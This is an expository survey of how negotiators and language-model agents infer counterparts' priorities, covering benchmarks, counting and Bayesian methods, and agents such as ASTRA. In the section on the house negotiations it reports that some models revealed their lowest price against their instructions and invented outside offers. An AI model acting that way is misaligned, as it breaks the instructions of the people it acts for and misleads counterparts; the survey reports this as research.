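Every score depends on what the researcher counts as the right answer. In CaSiNo, each player's assigned priority order is known, but a player may act against it. Chawla and colleagues found that some players gave away their top items out of empathy, which misled their program. The dialogue may also contain too little evidence to recover the order. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, read 100 dialogues and identified the assigned order in only 75% of them after five of the counterpart's messages. A program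 that scores 70% may be close to the limit of what the text allows.

NegotiationToM uses annotators' judgement instead, so the graduate students' 91% there measures agreement with other readers. Annotators can share a mistake. In one sample dialogue, a player says that food matters more than firewood, then offers two packages of food in return for two of water and all the firewood. The annotators kept food first and firewood last. They may be right, since the player could have been asking a lot in return for food, but the offer suggests otherwise. Deception makes the problem worse, because if a counterpart tells the fixed-pie lie and the annotators believe it, a model that infers the counterpart's real preferences loses marks.

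Language models wrote PersuasiveToM's dialogues and most of its labels, so a model that shares their tendencies may score well without being any better at understanding people.

Self-report is the obvious choice for measuring beliefs and concerns, which an experimenter can't assign the way CaSiNo assigns priorities. The earlier trials of post-settlement settlement also relied on self-report. But people may not have firm preferences, may not know why they resist a proposal, or may hide their reasons. Timing matters too, because a persuadee who answers a questionnaire after the conversation may report views that the conversation changed.

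A simulator's hidden settings, such as the reservation value that Zhang and colleagues give their simulated buyer or seller, are exact and easy to produce, but the simulator may not behave as a person with those settings would. *A Thousand Faces* (2026) shows how much the choice of simulator can matter. When DeepSeek wrote all the persuasive messages by one fixed method, persuasion succeeded 35% of the time with GPT-5 nano playing the persuadee and judging the outcome, but only 6% of the time with Qwen3.6-35B in those roles. When DeepSeek filled those roles too and used the strongest method, the success rate was 37% on the paper's new benchmark and between 89% and 100% on three others. A partner model that works well on one simulated persuadee may only have learned how that simulator behaves.

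### Reading a dialogue and taking part in one

Chan et al. and Yu et al. acknowledge that their benchmarks test the model as an observer. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model that succeeds as an observer may not succeed in interaction, and that observer tests often rely on facts a participant wouldn't have at the time. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper et al. (2026) make the same objection and use an interactive persuasion task instead.

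Scoring partial dialogues, as Chawla and colleagues do, removes the advantage of hindsight, but reading a transcript still differs from taking part in two ways. A participant can influence the evidence. Dana could have asked Omar whether he ever used the grinder, while a reader of the transcript has to work with whatever she did ask. A participant also has to think about what the counterpart wants without a test question as a reminder.

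A model may not use what it has inferred about the other party unless the prompt reminds it to. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers that a user wants firewood, then offers water when simply told to negotiate. In the paper's experiments, human judges rated how well replies reflected the other party's mental state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3-8B's replies scored 0.165 with an ordinary instruction and 0.275 when the model first wrote down what it thought the other party believed, wanted and intended. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose only from 0.140 to 0.160. Both are small, older models that answered only about 40% of NegotiationToM's desire questions correctly, so some of their poor replies probably came from misjudging what the other party wanted.

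Better inference can also improve bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on demonstrations by GPT-5.2, which wrote out an inference about the other party and a forecast of its reaction alongside each move. The small model improved at both the measured reasoning and negotiating. Requiring it to write out such reasoning without the training did not make it a better negotiator.

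Tests on finished dialogues remain useful because every model gets the same evidence. In live negotiations, a model that asks better questions has an easier inference problem, so its accuracy reflects both how well it asks and how well it infers. To separate these skills, researchers need to score the model's estimates during its own negotiations, then give the same transcripts to other models and compare their estimates.

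## Getting evidence: statements, offers, questions and lies

A negotiator learns a counterpart's preferences from what the counterpart says, proposes, refuses and leaves out. The table gives examples from the campsite game.

| Evidence | Example | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "We need water" | Water ranks high | The speaker may be lying, or may need everything |
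| Implied statement | "We like to go on runs" | Water probably ranks high | The listener may draw the wrong inference |
| Offer | Asks for two food and one water | Food ranks above water | The player may have asked only for what seemed obtainable |
| Refusal | Won't swap food for firewood | Food is worth at least as much as firewood | The player may be holding out for a better swap |
| Concession | Gives up firewood first | Firewood ranks low | The player may be acting out of sympathy |
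| Silence | Never mentions food | Food ranks low | The player may be hiding a strong interest in food |

Researchers who build programs that bargain with each other have mostly ignored statements, which they regard as "cheap talk" because the speaker loses nothing by making a false one. A false offer can hurt the proposer, since the other side may accept it. But offers are harder to interpret than they look, because they depend on both what the proposer wants and what the proposer thinks the other side wants. For example, a player who believes you are desperate for water may leave it to you despite wanting it too.

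Sympathy causes the same problem, but the surrounding words often resolve it. Empathetic giveaways misled Chawla and colleagues' program, but their human expert found them easier to interpret. Silence was harder to deal with, because some players talked mainly about their top item and said little that would help anyone rank the other two.

People also reveal less about what they want when knowing it would be more useful. Chawla and colleagues' best program got the whole preference order right in 69% of negotiations with low integrative potential, but only 60% of those with high potential. Their explanation is that players who want the same things compete harder, so they state more preferences and make more offers.

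### Counting mentions and offers

The simplest way to estimate priorities is to count. In 2015, Zahra Nazari and colleagues proposed giving each issue two scores. The statement score is the number of favourable mentions minus unfavourable ones, so "I like gold more than spices" adds a point to gold. The offer score is the amount a party claims divided by the amount it leaves to the other side. The issue's estimated weight is the average of the two scores.

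Suppose Priya, a player in the campsite game, says her family needs water and goes running every morning. She then offers to take two packages of water, two of food and one of firewood, leaving the other player one of water, one of food and two of firewood.

| Issue | Statement score | Offer score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 1 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1.5 |
| Food | 0 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 |
| Firewood | 0 | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 | 0.25 |

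Together, her statements and her offer rank water first, food second and firewood third. Her statements alone would leave food and firewood tied, and her offer alone would leave water and food tied. The remark about running adds nothing, because this kind of count includes only issues the speaker names.

Now suppose Priya hears that the other player's daughter is ill, and gives up one of her two packages of water. If the program scores her new offer, water's offer score falls to 0.5 and its average to 0.75, below food's. Her priorities haven't changed, so the estimate is now wrong.

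The arithmetic has other weaknesses. The number of mentions has no upper limit, so a talkative counterpart's statements will outweigh their offers. The offer score is undefined when somebody claims every package of an item. In free conversation, somebody first has to label which remarks are preferences and which are offers. This labelling is expensive and needs expertise, which is partly why Chawla and colleagues trained a program to read dialogues directly.

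Even so, counting worked fairly well. Johnson (2021), in *An Intelligent Tutoring System's Approach for Negotiation Training*, reports that Nazari and colleagues tested counts of statements, offers and both combined on negotiations between people, and that the combined count was the most accurate. Those negotiators averaged 5.8 offers and 9.9 statements of preference. In Johnson's data, people who bargained with a computer agent through menus averaged only 3.7 offers and 2.1 statements, and the counts often tied. Johnson therefore also treated items that neither side had claimed as unwanted, dividing the amount claimed by the amount given plus the amount left over.

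Johnson tested this version on 477 negotiations, in which people and computer agents divided gold, iron, spices and bananas. The combined count was again the most accurate at inferring the agents' priorities. Statements alone did reasonably well, and offers alone did worse against most of the agents. Participants also ranked the agent's priorities. The most accurate third did about as well as the combined count, partly because they were selected for accuracy. The other two thirds did much worse, so they didn't make full use of the evidence they had.

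How much an agent's offers revealed depended on what it assumed about the participant. Some of Johnson's agents first assumed that the participant's priorities differed from theirs. Those that also opened ambitiously demanded everything they wanted most and offered everything they wanted least, which made their priorities easy to see. Others assumed that the participant wanted the same things, so they split each issue evenly and revealed very little. Johnson notes that people who make this assumption also tend to split issues evenly. The assumption therefore leads them to overlook good trades and to make offers that give the other side no hint of those trades.

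More accurate estimates of a partner's priorities did not reliably lead to better deals in *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020). In the study, 232 Americans negotiated the salary, bonus, stock options and holiday in a job offer with a computer agent that played the hiring manager. The agent inferred participants' priorities more accurately when it counted their offers as well as their statements, but the two sides' combined points were about the same overall. The more accurate estimate raised the total only when the agent's own offers revealed little about what it wanted.

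The style of the agent's offers made more difference. The combined score averaged 106.2 out of a possible 128 when the agent conceded most on the issues it cared about least, and 102.3 when it made its offers as uninformative as possible. But participants were worse at ranking the agent's priorities when its offers were informative, so apparently a person can benefit from a good swap without understanding why the other side proposed it.

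A count produces a ranking but no estimate of how likely that ranking is to be right. The main alternative is a Bayesian estimate, which weighs each remark or offer by how probable it would be under each possible priority order. In negotiations between programs, counting has often been more accurate despite its simplicity. Researchers have also used both methods for agents that negotiate with people, as in *Comparing The Accuracy of Frequentist and Bayesian Models in Human-Agent Negotiation* (Johnson and Gratch, 2021).

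### What a question is worth

A negotiator can also ask for the information directly. The information in an answer can be measured in bits. With n equally likely possibilities, the uncertainty is log₂ n bits, so each halving of the possibilities removes one bit. In the campsite game, there are six possible priority orders, so the uncertainty starts at log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. A truthful answer to "What matters most to you?" leaves two orders, or 1 bit, so it removes 1.58 bits. A truthful answer to "Do you prefer food to water?" leaves three orders and removes only 1 bit. Asking for the top item and then which of the other two is preferred always reveals the full order in two questions, while asking only for comparisons between two items can take three.

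An answer that removes more bits of uncertainty doesn't always add more points. Suppose A has the same priorities as in the earlier swap, with food first and firewood last, and the pair want the highest possible total. Before A asks anything, each item is worth 4 points to B on average, so a good plan is to give A all the food and B all the firewood, for an expected total of 39. Knowing B's full order would raise the average to 40, but so would knowing only B's top item. The first question is therefore worth one point to the pair. The second would remove another bit but add nothing to the total, although it could still help A predict which offers B will accept.

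The first question adds so little partly because A already had a good plan without it. The near-even split described earlier, which gives A two food, one water and one firewood, averages only 37 points over B's possible orders. Asking could add three points to the total for a player who would otherwise settle for that split.

All this assumes that B answers truthfully. If B names a wrong item one time in five, choosing at random between the other two, the question removes 0.66 bits of uncertainty instead of 1.58.

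Asking also has drawbacks. It uses a turn, and the counterpart will often ask the same question back. If A answers honestly and B doesn't, B can use A's answer to tell the fixed-pie lie, which earlier put a 4-point package of water at stake. A question's wording can also reveal a preference, since a player who asks only about firewood probably wants some.

A proposed swap can reveal the same information as a question. Suppose A offers one firewood for one food, and B accepts whenever the swap would be a gain. B's reply then rules out three of the six preference orders, just as a truthful answer to "Do you prefer firewood to food?" would. Unlike a misleading answer to the question, a misleading reply to the offer leaves B 1 or 2 points worse off, because B either refuses a good swap or accepts a bad one.

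People seem to probe much more than some language models do. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared human negotiations over the price of a house with negotiations between copies of the same model. The seller could accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer could pay up to $235,000. Four OpenAI models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, each played 100 negotiations. Active listening and empathetic probing made up 30% of the strategies people used, but less than 5% of those used by any of the models.

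The median price people agreed on was $230,000, halfway between the limits. With GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini it was $225,000, so the buyer got the whole gain. Sellers played by o4-mini and both GPT-4.1 models often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions, which left the buyer with little reason to probe.

These figures are a rough guide. GPT-4.1 labelled the strategies, and its agreement with human annotators averaged 0.62. All four models were small, and newer ones have since replaced them. A model may also behave differently with a person than with a copy of itself. Still, the gap is large. Moore and colleagues found a related weakness in persuasion, where o3, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, failed to elicit information it needed.

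### ASTRA: asking, checking and making offers

A designer can make an agent ask questions instead of letting the language model decide whether to ask. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) does this for the campsite game. Its agent uses the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to model the counterpart and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to choose offers.

1. Early in the negotiation, if the agent has no estimate of the counterpart's priorities, it asks about them. If the answer is unclear, it assumes that they are the opposite of its own.
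2. As new messages arrive, the agent updates its estimate. A separate module checks that the estimate is consistent with how the counterpart behaves, including the offers it makes.
3. The agent accepts an offer that is worth at least as much to it as its own last proposal. It walks away if the counterpart makes no concession for three turns in a row, or twice offers less than the agent would get without a deal despite a warning.
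4. Otherwise, it classifies the counterpart's latest offer as fair or unfair. It also labels the counterpart generous, neutral or greedy, according to whether the counterpart now asks for fewer points than in its previous offer, the same number or more.
5. An optimiser then searches for good counter-offers. It maximises the agent's points plus (1 − λ) times the counterpart's estimated points, subject to a cap on the agent's points. GPT-4o sets λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives the counterpart's points less weight. The agent repeats the search with λ up to 0.3 higher or lower and the cap up to 10 points lower, then keeps the best results.
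6. GPT-4o judges how likely the counterpart is to accept each candidate and how well it fits one of nine bargaining tactics. The agent proposes the candidate with the best combined score.

In the first step, the agent assumes the opposite of what most people assume. If the agent is wrong, it may propose a swap that the counterpart refuses, and the refusal is useful evidence.

A small example shows why the optimiser needs the estimate. Suppose the agent has A's priorities and the cap is 23 points. The agent can reach 23 with three food and two water, or with two food, one water and three firewood. If the counterpart has B's priorities, the first deal gives them 19 points and the second only 11. If the agent wrongly believed the counterpart shared its priorities, it would calculate that both deals gave them 13 points and have no reason to prefer the first.

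In step 5, the agent adjusted λ much as its designers intended. On average it chose about 0.9 against a greedy counterpart, 0.5 against a neutral one and 0.3 against a generous one.

Kwon and colleagues ran 100 simulated negotiations in each condition, with another language model as the counterpart. The version without ASTRA lacks the procedure for choosing offers. The last two rows show the full agent against counterparts instructed to be greedy or fair.

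| Agent and counterpart | Agent's points when they agreed | Agent's points overall | Counterpart's points overall | Walked away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ASTRA | 24.3 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 16% |
| Without ASTRA | 20.8 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 4% |
| With ASTRA, greedy counterpart | 24.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 85% |
| With ASTRA, fair counterpart | 25.2 | 18.2 | 10.8 | 35% |

Over all negotiations, the agent gained 1.1 points and the counterpart lost 3.4, so the pair did worse in total. Kwon and colleagues emphasise the agent's gain of 3.6 points in negotiations that ended in agreement. This comparison favours an agent that walks away from difficult counterparts, because it leaves out the negotiations without agreement, in which the agent got only 5 points. Against the greedy counterpart, the agent's firmness led to very few deals.

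Human experts did prefer its offers. Six of them rated how well each offer served the agent's goals on a four-point scale, and its offers averaged 2.91, compared with 1.98 for the other language model's. None of these comparisons removed only the asking or only the consistency check, so they don't show how much either contributes.

### False priorities, bluffs and changes of mind

A consistency check is useful partly because counterparts lie. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations*, Nazari and Gratch tested the theory behind the fixed-pie lie on a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and confirmed that it applied there too.

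A claim to have identical priorities therefore deserves suspicion, especially when it comes straight after you have stated your own. Suppose you tell 30 counterparts in the campsite game your order of priorities. On average, five of them share it. If one in five of the other 25 falsely claims to share it, there will be five false claims alongside the five true ones, so only half the claims will be true. Asking before you reveal anything makes the lie harder to tell, because the counterpart doesn't yet know which order to copy.

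Offers provide another way to check a counterpart's statements. In the earlier example of the lie, A claimed to want firewood most, then water, then food. A's offer implied the reverse order, because A kept all the food, most of the water and no firewood. B could weight A's statements by the share of their pairwise comparisons that A's offers support. Here the offer supports none of the three comparisons, so B would ignore what A said and rely on the offer.

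This rule would also discount honest statements from someone like Priya, who gave up water out of sympathy. A careful liar could also pass the check by making offers that fit the false order, but A would then have to keep firewood and give away food, and would lose much of what the lie was meant to gain.

B can also test the claim with a counteroffer. If B offers A one firewood for one food, A would gain 2 points under its stated priorities but lose 2 under its real ones, so a refusal would suggest that A was lying. The test carries some risk, because B loses 2 points if A was telling the truth and accepts. B could reduce the risk by first asking how A would feel about such a swap. Jonathan Gratch, who helped develop the theory of the lie, suggests in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal* that future participants should learn how and when to make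 counteroffers, which could force a lying computer to reveal its real priorities. A liar who is exposed could also lose future deals, since people are less willing to trust someone who has misled them.

Bluffs about alternatives are harder to test this way. If Omar says he has another buyer at £900 and later accepts £850, Dana can infer that he was probably bluffing, but by then the price is settled. Before that, she could ask for details that a bluffer would have to invent, or show that she is willing to leave. In the house negotiations, Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented an alternative 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, against 3% for people. Models invented alternatives more often when they had no details about the house or the local market to argue from.

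A counterpart who contradicts an earlier statement may also have changed their mind. A camper who finds a working tap, for example, no longer needs much water. A simple count gives old remarks as much weight as new ones, so five early mentions of water would outweigh two later requests for food. Giving recent evidence more weight would fix this, but would discard useful information when priorities are fixed, as they are in CaSiNo.

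Asking is often the easiest way to find out what a surprising offer means. In their salary study, Johnson and Gratch suggest that an agent should state what it infers from an offer, for example by asking a person who concedes holiday whether it matters little to them. The person can then correct a mistaken inference before the agent bases its next offer on it.

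## Updating beliefs about priorities with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a probability for every priority order, unlike a count of mentions and offers, and lets a negotiator combine remarks and offers in one calculation.

1. List the candidate partner types. In the campsite game, these are the six possible priority orders.
2. Give each type a prior, which is its probability before any evidence arrives. With nothing to go on, each order gets 1/6.
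3. When the counterpart makes an offer, estimate how probable that offer would be from each type. This number is the likelihood.
4. When the counterpart says something informative, estimate a likelihood for the words in the same way.
5. Multiply each type's prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

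In symbols, P(type | evidence) = P(type) × P(evidence | type) / Σ [P(type′) × P(evidence | type′)], where the sum runs over all the candidate types. Only the relative sizes of the likelihoods affect the update, so an offer that every type was equally likely to make leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Bayes' rule is easy to apply once the likelihoods are known, but they are hard to estimate. Nobody knows exactly how often a person who wants water most would say "we need water", or what that person would ask for in the third round. Every Bayesian partner model therefore depends on assumptions about how people with given priorities talk and bargain.

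### Guessing how fast the counterpart concedes

Early Bayesian negotiating programs learned a single number, such as the opponent's reservation value when price was the only issue, or matched the opponent to one of a few profiles they already had. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) showed how a program could learn the opponent's preferences over several issues during one negotiation, from offers alone.

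In their method, a type consists of a ranking of the issues and a value shape for each issue. The ranking determines each issue's weight, which is 2r / (n(n + 1)) for n issues, where r runs from 1 for the least important issue to n for the most important. Three issues therefore get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The shape describes which outcomes the opponent likes on that issue. Value may fall steadily as the quantity rises, as it does for a buyer when the price goes up, or rise steadily, as it does for a seller. It may also peak in between, as it might for a shop that wants neither too little stock nor too much. In the campsite game, more of an item is always better, so only the ranking is unknown.

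Given a type, the program can calculate what an offer is worth to the opponent, but it also needs an estimate of how much the opponent is currently trying to get. Hindriks and Tykhonov assumed that the opponent starts near its best possible deal and then concedes at a constant rate, so that its target utility in round t is u′ = 1 − 0.05t, on a scale where the best deal is worth 1. By round ten, the opponent should be asking for deals worth half as much to it as its best one.

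The likelihood of an offer depends on how close its value under a type, u, comes to that target:

P(offer | type) ∝ exp(−(u − u′)² / 2σ²)

This is a bell curve centred on the target. The standard deviation, σ, sets how far real offers may stray from the path. A small σ makes the program learn quickly, but Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too small a value can lead it to wrong conclusions. They also admit that assuming steady concessions may not always be realistic, but argue that a negotiator usually has to concede something to get a deal.

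Some offers are uninformative whatever the target. If a camper opens by asking for all nine packages, the request is worth 36 points under every priority order, so the six likelihoods are equal and the posterior is the same as the prior.

### A worked example

Suppose the counterpart in the campsite game says "we need water". A simple assumption is that people mention an item in proportion to its value to them. With items worth 5, 4 and 3 points, the likelihood of the remark is 5/12 if water ranks first, 4/12 if it ranks second and 3/12 if it ranks last. If each of the six possible priority orders starts with a probability of 1/6, the remark raises the probability that water ranks first from 0.33 to 0.42. The rise is small because campers with other priorities also need water.

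The counterpart then asks to keep all three packages of water and two of firewood, leaving the food. Suppose the target utility is 24 points and the standard deviation is 3. If the counterpart's order is water, firewood, food, the offer is worth 3 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 23 points to them. It misses the target by 1, so its likelihood is proportional to exp(−1/18), or 0.95. If the order is food, firewood, water, the offer is worth 17 points and misses by 7, which gives exp(−49/18), or 0.07. The table shows the results for all six orders, for targets of 24 and 18.

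| Priority order | After the remark | Value of the offer | After the offer, target 24 | After the offer, target 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water, firewood, food | 0.21 | 23 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Water, food, firewood | 0.21 | 21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Firewood, water, food | 0.17 | 22 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Food, water, firewood | 0.17 | 18 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Firewood, food, water | 0.13 | 19 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Food, firewood, water | 0.13 | 17 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
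| *Water first, in total* | *0.42* | | *0.62* | *0.27* |

With a target of 24, the update sensibly makes water the probable top priority and food a very unlikely one. A human listener might also doubt that firewood comes first, since a player who preferred firewood could have asked for three packages of it and two of water. The formula doesn't account for this because it depends only on the value of the offer made, not on the other offers the player could have made.

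With a target of 18, the most probable order now starts with food, even though the counterpart has just offered to give all the food away. An order that makes the offer worth 23 points fits poorly with a target of 18, so the update favours orders that make the offer worth less to the person proposing it. The path that Hindriks and Tykhonov assumed could easily produce this mistake. In the campsite game, it starts at 36 points and falls by 1.8 a round, so it passes 24 around the seventh round and reaches 18 in the tenth. A counterpart who kept making the same offer would therefore seem to change priorities as the rounds went by.

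A wrong target does more damage when the standard deviation, σ, is small. If σ is 1 and the target is 24, one remark and one offer give the order water, firewood, food a probability of 0.84. If the target is 21, that probability is 0.08. If σ is 10, the offer raises the probability that water comes first only from 0.42 to 0.44. A negotiator who is unsure of the target should therefore choose a large σ and accept learning less from each offer.

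Multiplying likelihoods also assumes that each piece of evidence is new. If the counterpart says "we need water" five times and the program multiplies by the same likelihoods each time, the probability that water comes first climbs to 0.71. But someone who has said it once will probably repeat it, so the repetitions should count for much less than the original remark.

### Assuming less about concessions

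A negotiator can use the same method without guessing the opponent's path of concessions. *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation* (Chang and Fujita, 2023) assumes only that the opponent tends to concede over time. Its likelihood compares each offer with the one before it. If the new offer would be worth more to the opponent under some type, that type loses probability, and a larger improvement reduces it more. If the offer would be worth the same or less, the type receives the highest likelihood.

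Suppose the camper who asked for three water and two firewood now asks to swap one package of water for one of food. Under the three orders that rank food above water, the new request would be worth more to the camper than the old one, so those orders become less probable and the other three become more probable. This conclusion doesn't depend on assuming a particular target, such as 24 or 18.

Chang and Fujita tested their model on offers from 27 simulated opponents, each combining one of nine bargaining strategies with one of three levels of random noise. They measured the correlation between the estimated and true values of deals to the opponent. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and a negative correlation means the model tends to mistake bad deals for good ones. The table gives the average correlation over the whole negotiation for three of the strategies. HardHeaded and CUHKAgent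 are earlier negotiating agents whose opponent models Chang and Fujita used for comparison, and HardHeaded's model works by counting.

| When the opponent concedes | Chang and Fujita | Hindriks and Tykhonov | HardHeaded | CUHKAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly at the start | 0.78 | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| Steadily | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Mostly near the deadline | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

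The opponents in the top row give up most of what they want almost immediately, asking for only 37% of their best deal after 1% of the time. All three older models were worse than useless against them. The new model is better mainly because it avoids such failures, since CUHKAgent's model matched or slightly beat it against many of the other opponents. The older Bayesian model scored only 0.47 even when the opponent conceded steadily, so its assumption about how opponents concede can't be its only weakness.

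Another way to rely less on one guess is to combine several. In 2026, Ma, Wu and colleagues multiplied three likelihoods for the opponent's behaviour in *BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation*. The first is higher for types under which the opponent's offers become steadily less favourable to it, and the second is higher for types under which its early offers were among its best. The third depends on how similar offers and counteroffers are. They tested the model in 45 negotiation scenarios by predicting how much the opponent would value its own next offer. The typical error was 0.134 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.165 for the best of three alternatives.

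A good forecast of the next offer is useful, but it doesn't prove that the model has the opponent's priorities right. The three likelihoods also overlap. If an opponent opens with its favourite deals and then concedes, that behaviour fits two of them, so multiplying the likelihoods may count the same evidence twice and make the model overconfident.

All these tests used programs that exchange far more offers than people do. Chang and Fujita's opponents had up to 5,000 rounds, and those of Ma and colleagues had 500. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) reports that people exchange no more than about ten offers on average. With so few offers, the inferred priorities depend heavily on the assumptions built into the likelihood, and what the parties say becomes more valuable as evidence.

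### When there are more issues

Six types fit in a table, but the number of types grows quickly. With n issues and m possible value shapes for each, there are n! × mⁿ types. Five issues with three shapes each give 120 × 243, or 29,160 types, and ten issues with five shapes each give about 35 trillion, which is far too many to update one by one.

Hindriks and Tykhonov avoided the problem by learning each weight and each shape separately. The program keeps a few candidate weights and a few candidate shapes for every issue instead of listing complete preference profiles. With five of each, ten issues need only 100 probabilities. To update the weight of one issue after an offer, the program fills in its current best estimates for everything else, calculates what the offer would be worth under each candidate weight, and compares the results with the target. It uses the estimates from before the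 offer for every issue, so the order in which it updates the issues doesn't affect the results.

Storing the weights separately discards information about how they depend on each other. Suppose the evidence in the campsite game leaves two equally probable orders, one with water first and firewood second and the other with the two reversed. A program that uses this shortcut gives water and firewood each an even chance of being worth 5 points or 4, but it doesn't record that exactly one of them is worth 5. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/4 to the impossible case in which both are. The expected value of each item is still correct at 4.5 points, so the program's choice of counteroffer doesn't immediately get worse. However, the next update may be less accurate because it starts from incorrect probabilities for the counterpart's possible priorities.

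With four issues, the Bayesian agent reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to its opponent. A simpler agent that ignored the opponent's preferences got 0.64 and left the opponent 0.56. A third strategy, which used public knowledge about which outcomes resemble each other, got 0.78 and left the opponent 0.77. The results were weaker with ten issues, where the Bayesian agents used the shortcut. They performed about as well as the third strategy during the bargaining, though they ended with a somewhat better deal. Without prior knowledge of the issues, the Bayesian agent sometimes made offers that were worse for both sides than an earlier offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov judged their method by the deals it reached and left the accuracy of the learned preferences to later work.

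Cui and Lin mention alternatives for larger problems, such as continuous weights or a particle method, which tracks a sample of plausible types instead of all of them. Their own agent would need such a method, because its language model scores every candidate ranking of the issues each turn. There are six rankings in the campsite game, but 120 with five issues and more than 3.6 million with ten.

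### Combining words with offers

To use dialogue in a Bayesian update, a program has to convert it into likelihoods. A language model can first extract short, structured signals, for example that a party favours an issue, opposes an option or prefers one option to another. The program then assigns each signal a likelihood under every type and updates the posterior as it would after an offer.

A test published in April 2026 used GPT-4.1 for this, in a negotiation between six parties over a planned sports park. The developer, the tourism department, an environmental league, a labour union, the neighbouring cities and the mayor had to settle five issues, including federal funding and the damage to local ecology. Each party had a private minimum score, and only three of the 720 possible deals met all six minimums. The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method.

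The parties reached a deal that suited everyone in 62% of runs when the partner models used both words and offers, 56% when they used only offers, and 37% when GPT-4.1 negotiated with plain prompting. About three quarters of the improvement over plain prompting therefore came from the Bayesian treatment of offers. The further gain of six percentage points from adding words is less certain, since its 95% confidence interval, with 500 runs per method, is roughly 0 to 12 points.

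Other results were mixed. Using words as well as offers lowered the rate of partial agreement, in which a deal suits some of the parties but not all. The estimates of the parties' preferences were only slightly better than those GPT-4.1 produced when asked for them directly, with an average error of 159 against 163. The better deals may therefore be partly due to how the agents used the estimates.

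Two features of the design may have held the method back. The prompt required GPT-4.1 to extract at least one signal from every party, so even a party that had revealed nothing would have supplied "evidence". Models already tend to name a preference even when nobody has given one. The candidate types also fitted some parties badly. The environmental league cared only about ecology, worth up to 55 points, and the kind of infrastructure, worth up to 45. Weights based on rank give the top two of five issues only 60% of the total, so no candidate type could describe a party with no interest in the other three. The method also assumed that everybody told the truth.

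### Scoring the whole dialogue

At every turn, the language model in Cui and Lin's agent for the campsite game scores the whole dialogue, including any offers, against each of the six priority orders, rather than extracting separate signals. The program then limits extreme scores, shrinks the differences between them and converts them into probabilities, using 16 samples. Cui and Lin call this procedure the teacher, and the model they trained to imitate it the student.

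The results, published in May 2026, come from 1,054 turns in 150 CaSiNo dialogues kept out of the training data. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Teacher, Llama-3.1-8B scoring the whole dialogue | 0.085 |
| Student, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.114 |
| Keyword rules | 0.134 |
| Uniform guess | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B giving the probabilities directly | 0.163 |
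| Llama-3.1-8B scoring one message at a time, best setting | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to reason step by step | 0.194 |

A program that always gave the true order a probability of 35% and divided the rest evenly would score 0.085. With a probability of 25%, it would score 0.114. A uniform guess gives the true order 17%. The teacher therefore extracts some information from the dialogue, but on an average turn it is far from identifying the counterpart's order. The average includes opening messages, which often contain no evidence about that order. The keyword rules did only slightly better than a uniform guess, which suggests that much of the useful evidence is in remarks that don't state a preference outright.

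Cui and Lin trained the student on about 10,000 examples that the teacher had generated. Training a model on another model's output is known as distillation, and here it gave them a single model in place of several components. People often use distillation to get a smaller, faster model, but this teacher was already an 8-billion-parameter model, and the student's test run took longer, at about 100 minutes against 31. The student produced valid probabilities on all 1,054 turns, though its moves hardly depended on them.

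Cui and Lin's figures suggest that the student is overconfident, although they describe its beliefs as well calibrated. The student gave the order it ranked most likely an average probability of 72.5%, but that order was right 51.8% of the time. A negotiator who relied on those probabilities would make too many risky offers. The student's Brier score is still better than that of a uniform guess because it picks the right order often enough to make up for its overconfidence.

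Cui and Lin estimated Llama-3.3-70B's probabilities by asking it for the counterpart's order five times and using the share of votes for each answer. Five votes give a crude estimate. A model that answered at random would score 0.167 on average, rather than the 0.139 of a uniform guess, because five votes cannot divide evenly among six orders. Llama's 0.194 is still worse than 0.167, so it was probably overconfident, but the voting method accounts for some of the gap between its score and the student's.

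### Why one message at a time failed

The textbook procedure scores each new message and multiplies the result into the running posterior. Cui and Lin tried this with a range of settings, none of which beat a uniform guess. The priority order it rated most likely was correct on at most 12.8% of turns, compared with 16.7% by chance, and the estimates got worse as the dialogue went on. The setting that flattened the scores most gave the best Brier score, but only because it pushed the probabilities closer to uniform.

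Their explanation is that the language model's scores for single messages are not reliable as conditional probabilities. Multiplying these scores across messages makes the problem much worse. Suppose a model scores one wrong order 20% higher than the rest on every message, regardless of content. After seven messages, roughly the average number of predictions per dialogue in this test, that order would be 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, times as probable as each of the others. It would have a posterior of 0.42 without any evidence in its favour.

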